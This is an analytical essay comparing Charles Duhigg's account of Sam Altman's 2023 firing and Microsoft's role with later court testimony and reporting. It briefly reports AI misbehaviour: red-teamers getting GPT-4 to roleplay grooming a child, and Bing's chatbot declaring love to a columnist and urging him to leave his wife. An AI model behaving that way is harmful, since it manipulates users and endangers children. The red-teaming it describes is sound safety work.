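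Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* shows how seriously Sutskever took the prospect of AGI. In the summer of 2023, according to a researcher who was present, he told a group of new colleagues that they would build a bunker before OpenAI released AGI. Hao also reports that he thought Altman's behaviour was slowing down research and ruining any chance of sound decisions about safety. Someone who simply wanted OpenAI to go slower would not have complained about slow research, so Sutskever seems to have wanted AGI built soon, by a company whose leader he could believe.

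Other insiders were more worried about priorities. After GPT-4 came out, Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, told board members in an email that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission". He said it put product and revenue first, AI capabilities and research second, and safety third. In mid-2023 Leike and Sutskever took charge of a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people, and OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got between one and two percent. OpenAI disputes this. When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point, saying the promise had never been realistic.

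There was a debate over safety at OpenAI, and some of it reached the directors in writing. Duhigg's claim that there was "no debate" is too strong, unless he meant only that Altman and the directors were not openly arguing over whether to release a particular product. He may well have meant that, since he specified a debate "in which people were disagreeing with one another".

OpenAI's directors had more reason than most boards to treat their chief executive's honesty as a safety matter, because they were unusually dependent on what he told them. They were part-time, and Toner told the court, as Robertson and Lopatto reported, that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. The directors therefore had no test result with which to overrule him. McCauley testified that the nonprofit board's main means of overseeing the business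 "was being called into question", because the directors could not trust the information they were getting. A sceptic could reply, with some justification, that every board needs an honest chief executive, and that calling this need "safety" only makes an ordinary complaint sound nobler.

Sworn testimony from named directors and memos written before the firing confirm Duhigg's article on this point. In the newsletter interview, he was right that the firing was not a vote against fast releases, but he left out the safety reviews and the reason the directors cared so much about candour.

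### The protocol for safe release

The rest of Duhigg's discussion of safety is about Microsoft's products, and it is far more detailed than his account of the board. Nearly 350 people at Microsoft, including programmers, lawyers and policy experts, worked on what the company called responsible AI. Some of them formed "red teams" that tried to make GPT-4 misbehave before customers could. In one test, a team member told the model to play a sexual predator grooming a child, and it did so alarmingly well. Sarah Bird, who ran the engineering side of the work, ordered new safeguards.

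Microsoft then used human feedback to adjust the model. Hundreds of workers asked it questions, some of them borderline, compared two answers and picked the better one. From hundreds of thousands of these choices, the model learned patterns in what people preferred. Engineers also attached hidden instructions to every question a user typed, such as an order to stop responding if the user asked about explicit sexual activity. To find gaps in these instructions, they had copies of GPT-4 talk to one another, for millions of exchanges each, and try to provoke inappropriate responses. They revised the instructions after each failure.

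Microsoft released the Office Copilots to big companies first and widened access as it learned how those companies were using them. Scott told Duhigg that "you have to experiment in public," and Microsoft settled some internal disagreements that way. When staff disagreed over whether an image generator's pictures of empty shelves would feed panic about the pandemic, Scott and Bird released a limited version, saw that users weren't bothered, and left the generator unchanged.

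None of the later evidence shows that these safeguards were fake or useless. The India test does not show how well the red teams worked, and GPT-4 Turbo did go through its review. Farrow and Marantz, who are much more critical of OpenAI than Duhigg was, write that the lapses caused no security crises. The trial did not test the products either. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4* quotes the judge telling the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety of AI".

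Duhigg describes how engineers made a product safer and calls this a protocol for releasing AI. A release protocol also needs someone who can refuse permission and a rule that nobody releases a product without it. The joint safety board was supposed to fill that role, but the article never mentions it. Microsoft, whose caution Duhigg describes at length, bypassed the board in India in 2022, before the launch that the article presents as the company's first product built on GPT-4. The following year, Altman told Murati that another model could skip the board's review. The model was reviewed because Murati, to her credit, did not take his word for it, but a protocol that depends on one executive double-checking another is not well developed.

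Duhigg's account of the new Bing's launch in February 2023 also omits its most awkward episode. He reports that downloads jumped eightfold, but not that within days the chatbot declared its love for a New York Times columnist and urged him to leave his wife, or that Microsoft then limited how long people could talk to it. Scott might call this experimenting in public, and the fix did come quickly, but it is a strange omission from an article about how carefully the companies released their products.

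The safeguards in the protocol Duhigg describes existed, and people worked hard on them, but the approval step was unreliable during the period he covers. One Microsoft executive told him that OpenAI's staff had been ready to move to Microsoft during the crisis because they knew it was "the best place, the safest place" to continue their work. Campbell, however, told the jury that she signed the letter demanding Altman's return because she was afraid that without him OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

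## The roles of Murati, Sutskever and Microsoft

Murati had checked Altman's statement about the lawyers and sent GPT-4 Turbo for review anyway. She had far more to do with Altman's firing than Duhigg's article suggests. In the article, the directors tell her of their decision the evening before they announce it and get her to promise to keep quiet. She agrees to become interim chief executive "without enthusiasm", and by the weekend she is working with Nadella to bring Altman back. The directors had taken her agreement to mean that she supported them or at least wouldn't fight them, and Duhigg treats this as simply a blunder.

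Court filings reviewed by GeekWire also show that the directors told Murati the night before, which confirms the timing in Duhigg's third claim. But he doesn't mention that they trusted her because she had supplied much of their evidence against Altman.

### Murati's complaints

In September 2022 Murati wrote a list of complaints about Altman and apparently gave it to him. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, quotes her as saying that "constant panic" over projects and people led to "chaos and churn". She asked Altman to bring his concerns to her so that she would not have to hear them from others. Much of the list is about how he could fix things, which suggests that she expected to keep working for him.

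A year later her complaints reached the board. According to Al-Sibai's summary of Hagey's account, Sutskever phoned Toner and suggested that she talk to Murati, without saying what was on his mind. Murati told Toner that for weeks Altman had brought someone from human resources to their one-to-one meetings, and that he stopped only when she promised not to share certain information with the board.

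She also gave Sutskever material for a memo to the directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his October 2025 testimony, he says that "most or all" of the screenshots in it came from her. A set of texts between Altman and Brockman also came from her, as did the story that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, which she said she had heard from Lightcap.

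Some of this was known well before the trial. Fortune (2024), citing an earlier New York Times report, wrote that Murati had sent Altman a private memo questioning his management and had shared her concerns with the board, which used them in forcing him out.

Although Murati had complained about Altman, she told the court that she had still wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for clearer reasons for firing him, Tech Economy reported. Asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. She could have believed everything in the screenshots and still thought that removing him overnight would wreck the company.

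It is harder to believe that Murati had no idea what the material was for, because it included other people's private texts and a story about Altman's last job, which go well beyond feedback on a manager. Sutskever thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown her the finished memo, though he didn't definitely remember doing so. Mowshowitz's post on the deposition quotes a summary in which Sutskever "plotted over a year with Mira", but the testimony does not support that. Sutskever said that he himself had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but did not say that Murati had.

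### Her change of side

Field reports that Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2.30 on Monday morning, Altman asked whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." She told him that the board wanted a new chief executive that night, whom she called "rando twitch guy", and that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Later that morning she told Scott that the board was close to resigning. She was the first to sign the staff letter, although Farrow and Marantz write that "even Murati eventually signed", which suggests she was slow to do so. Duhigg's article is closer to Field's account, since it says that Murati and her colleagues wrote the letter.

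Duhigg says that Nadella kept in touch with Murati to find out what she was learning from the board, which was "not much". Yet on the Sunday night Murati texted Altman, "They've walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". The directors may not have done this until late in the weekend, but some of those reasons had come from Murati herself, and she knew much more about the case against Altman than a reader of the article would guess.

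Toner gave the trial's harshest account of Murati's conduct. She testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, but that once Altman was gone Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and seemed uninterested in telling her staff that she had influenced the decision. Murati had said that she didn't want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the firing. Toner said that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati's own support would have legitimized the firing.

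The interviewer Emily Chang put that line to Murati in June 2026, in *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter* (2026). Murati answered that without her OpenAI would "quite likely" have imploded. She stood by the feedback she had given the directors. She said she took the interim post because they asked her to, and changed course when she realized their decision might be catastrophic. She said she regretted not having "paused more on understanding the transition plan", because there turned out not to be one.

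Murati and Toner agree about most of what happened but disagree about whether Murati could have prevented the firing from being reversed. Murati treats the staff revolt as something she had to deal with, whereas Toner thinks Murati could have calmed it. Brockman and several senior researchers had resigned by the Friday night, so the revolt did not begin with Murati, and nobody can know whether she could have stopped it by speaking frankly. Toner's remark about the wind may fit the first day or two, but by Sunday night Murati was openly trying to reverse the decision. Toner is more convincing when she says that Murati kept her own part from the staff, who were deciding whether to risk their jobs for Altman.

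### Sutskever's memos

Duhigg met Sutskever in July 2023 and quotes him on how AI will transform human life, but his account of the firing names Sutskever only as one of four directors. Sutskever had set out the case against Altman in a 52-page memo and written a separate memo on Brockman, after one or all of the three outside directors asked him for screenshots (he thought it was most likely D'Angelo). On the first page of the Altman memo, he alleged "a consistent pattern of lying". He said at the deposition that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination".

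Sutskever sent the memos as disappearing emails, and only to the outside directors. He feared leaks and believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Al-Sibai says the directors, in turn, worried that Sutskever might be a spy sent to test their loyalty.

Sutskever also explained the timing of Altman's removal, which Duhigg's article does not. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened because three directors left earlier in 2023.

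OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, used the deposition to show how little of the memo Sutskever had checked. He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo or to Lightcap about Y Combinator. The memo named other people as witnesses, and he did not know of any director who had talked to them. When Eddy asked why he had not checked, he said it "didn't occur to me". He had believed what Murati told him, and he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

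Sutskever and Murati both accuse Altman of dishonesty, but where Sutskever was repeating what Murati had told him, his account adds no independent evidence. He did have some first-hand evidence, such as his complaint that Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. The directors should have checked the second-hand claims before firing the head of one of the world's most closely watched companies. That would have taken a few phone calls, though each call would have raised the risk that Altman heard about it.

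### Sutskever's reversal

Duhigg's article doesn't mention that Sutskever changed sides, although Fortune (2023) had reported it on 20 November and his signature on the staff letter was public. Duhigg writes that nearly every employee signed the letter, but not that one of the signatories had helped to fire Altman three days earlier. Anyone relying on the article would think that the four directors stayed united until they gave in to outside pressure.

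In his deposition, Sutskever said he came to feel that OpenAI "would be destroyed" if Altman did not return. He had misjudged how the staff would react. Hagey wrote that Sutskever had expected them to cheer, but he denied this and said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He also described a meeting at which executives told the directors that losing Altman would destroy the company, and that this outcome was inconsistent with its mission. As he remembered it, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but for him the answer that weekend was "definitely" no.

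Farrow and Marantz report that Brockman's wife, Anna, also approached Sutskever at the office and pleaded with him to reconsider. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares. He said he wanted Altman back because the company would not survive otherwise, so his reversal does not mean he had decided Altman was honest.

Sutskever also testified that on the Saturday or Sunday the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Duhigg's account of the weekend does not mention these talks. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered Toner as the most supportive. Toner disputes his version, and Mowshowitz finds her highly credible. Both sides seem to agree that the talks were very brief.

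### Why the directors kept quiet

Two people familiar with the board's thinking told Duhigg that the directors stayed silent because they felt bound by confidentiality and were so overwhelmed that they "had limited bandwidth to engage with anyone, including Microsoft". Farrow and Marantz at least partly support the first reason, since they report that the board was following legal advice when it kept its public statement so short.

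Hagey adds that the directors were protecting Murati and felt they could not reveal how much of their evidence had come from her. She had informed on Altman, who might come back, and she was now supposed to lead a staff that largely adored him. Someone with knowledge of the conversation told Farrow and Marantz that Altman later told her people on his side were "finding bad things" about her and others who had opposed him. Altman does not recall this.

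The directors' plan depended on Murati keeping the company calm while they looked for a permanent chief executive. Instead, she became one of the leaders of the revolt. The directors were still keeping a secret for her, and their silence looked like proof that they had no case.

Protecting Murati cannot fully explain why the directors gave no examples. They knew about the Startup Fund, the ChatGPT launch and the unapproved GPT-4 features without her help, and could have cited any of them without exposing her. Duhigg notes that they would not even mention Altman's campaign against Toner. On the Sunday, they added in a statement that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they still gave no examples. Murati told Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning that statement.

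Duhigg's explanation of the silence is therefore complicated. Mowshowitz argues that the firing would have worked if the directors, Murati and Sutskever had been open about their reasons from the start. That is plausible, but besides loyalty, the employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. Farrow and Marantz report that the investment firm Thrive suspended a deal that would have let many of them cash in shares, and that Thrive suggested the deal would go ahead only if Altman returned. Duhigg's article does not mention this deal either.

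Duhigg had unusual access to Murati as well as to Microsoft. He had interviewed her on the record the previous summer, and the article portrays her sympathetically, covering her childhood in Albania, her admiration for people who are both optimists and realists, and her friendship with Scott. It omits what she had told the directors, which was the most important thing she did before the firing, and does not say whether Duhigg asked her about it. If people on the board's side were still keeping this secret in December 2023, they had a reason not to tell him.

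### Microsoft's three plans

Later evidence has supported the article's sections on Microsoft more strongly. In the opening scene, an unnamed OpenAI executive gives Nadella less than twenty minutes' notice of Altman's firing. According to GeekWire's account of the filings, it was Murati who warned him and Scott, ten to fifteen minutes before the board told Altman. "Mira sounded like she had been run over by a truck," Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend. The article also matches Nadella's testimony to the jury on 11 May 2026, reported by The Wealth Advisor, that someone had pulled him out of a meeting to tell him.

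In Duhigg's account, Nadella then phoned D'Angelo, who said only that Altman had not been consistently candid and that there had been no impropriety. Nadella's testimony supports the gist of this but does not confirm D'Angelo's exact words. Nadella said that he could not get clear answers from the directors and that there might have been some "jealousies", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

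In Duhigg's version, Microsoft's executives sketched the plans on a video call that Friday and then worked through them in order. They supported Murati (Plan A), then tried to get Altman reinstated (Plan B), and on Sunday night offered jobs to him and his colleagues (Plan C). The filings show a less orderly sequence. At 7.42 on Saturday morning, less than a day after the firing, Nadella texted Altman, "I have one idea." At 8.25 that evening he sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Altman replied "kk." The message said that the lawyers had finished the paperwork for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file it on Monday morning.

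So Microsoft had Plan C ready a day before it made the public offer, while talks about Altman's return to OpenAI were still going on. The plans' letters may not have meant much outside the call. On 21 November, Axios' *OpenAI's drama has two likely endings. Microsoft will like either one* (2023) called hiring Altman "Plan A" and his return to OpenAI "Plan B". Altman texted Murati about preparing for "plan b" if the board would not agree to his terms.

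Duhigg also makes Plan C sound more attractive than Nadella did under oath. He writes that the executives thought all three options were strong, and that owning whatever the new team invented might bring "a big windfall". Nadella confirmed in a deposition that absorbing OpenAI's staff would have cost about $25 billion, and said that the plan was "definitely not my preferred thing". He was more afraid that the staff would all go to a competitor. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury. Microsoft was a defendant in the case, accused of helping OpenAI to abandon its mission, so he had good reason to sound reluctant. But his reluctance is plausible, because $25 billion is a lot to pay for an uncertain windfall, and Duhigg writes that executives later decided they were better off without Plan C.

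Microsoft did pursue all three options, as Duhigg's fourth claim says, but they overlapped. His claim that Microsoft pressed the board by using money it had promised OpenAI but not yet handed over is still untested. The messages that GeekWire describes show close coordination with Altman and no threat to withhold the money. Musk's side picked those exhibits to support its own case, so it would presumably have included such a threat if it had found one.

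### Choosing the new board

Someone close to the Friday call told Duhigg that Microsoft wanted to "put some adults in charge". The article then reports that Taylor and Summers joined the board, but doesn't say what part Microsoft played in choosing them. The filings show what part it played, and they are the most important addition to Duhigg's account of the company.

On Tuesday 21 November, Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Smith to ask about possible directors. When he asked whether one candidate would be acceptable, Nadella answered, "No." Scott answered "strong no" to another, then "Strong strong no". The court did not release the names until Nadella testified. GeekWire then identified the candidate Scott rejected as Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Scott and Nadella also suggested candidates.

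GeekWire calls this "something closer to a shadow veto". The phrase fits Greene's case better than Summers's. Smith thought Summers "so mercurial" that relying on him was "too risky", but Altman said he would accept Summers and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Summers got the seat. Microsoft could not dictate who joined the board, but Altman was asking OpenAI's largest investor to approve the people who would oversee him and investigate his firing. He thanked the Microsoft executives and promised "a long-term configuration you can really depend on", which was a strange promise to make to an investor in a company that a nonprofit controlled.

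That night, in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), Nadella welcomed the new board as a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance", but did not mention that he had helped to vet it.

The filings also show that Microsoft did have some formal power before the crisis. Under the 2019 agreement, it could block "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, though it had no say over who ran OpenAI.

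### Whether Microsoft won

Duhigg reported that the outcome "has been seen as a huge victory for Microsoft". Many people did see it that way, including Meyer (2023) in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*. The article lists "a nonvoting board seat" among the gains, saying it would give Microsoft more influence "without attracting regulatory scrutiny". The Decoder's *Microsoft's billions can't buy a voting seat on new OpenAI board* reported that OpenAI called the position a "non-voting observer", which is not a director. Microsoft gave the position up in July 2024. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) pointed out that this removed a possible objection from antitrust regulators, so the seat was not as free of scrutiny as Microsoft had hoped.

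The crisis also made Nadella warier. Four people familiar with the talks told The New York Times that Altman had asked Nadella for billions of dollars more that autumn, and that Nadella was willing at first but reconsidered after the firing (*Microsoft and OpenAI's Close Partnership Shows Signs of Fraying*).

Microsoft did very well financially. OpenAI needed its approval to restructure in October 2025, and Microsoft emerged with a 27 percent stake, worth about $135 billion on paper, in a company valued at $500 billion. It also got rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a promise that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of its cloud services. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, described the concessions Microsoft won as substantial. These gains came more from Microsoft's early investment and its power to block the restructuring than from anything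 it did over that weekend in 2023.

Later events complicate Duhigg's account of a Microsoft victory. Microsoft kept the value of its investment in OpenAI but not its exclusive hold on the company. In the 2025 deal, it gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business, and six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.
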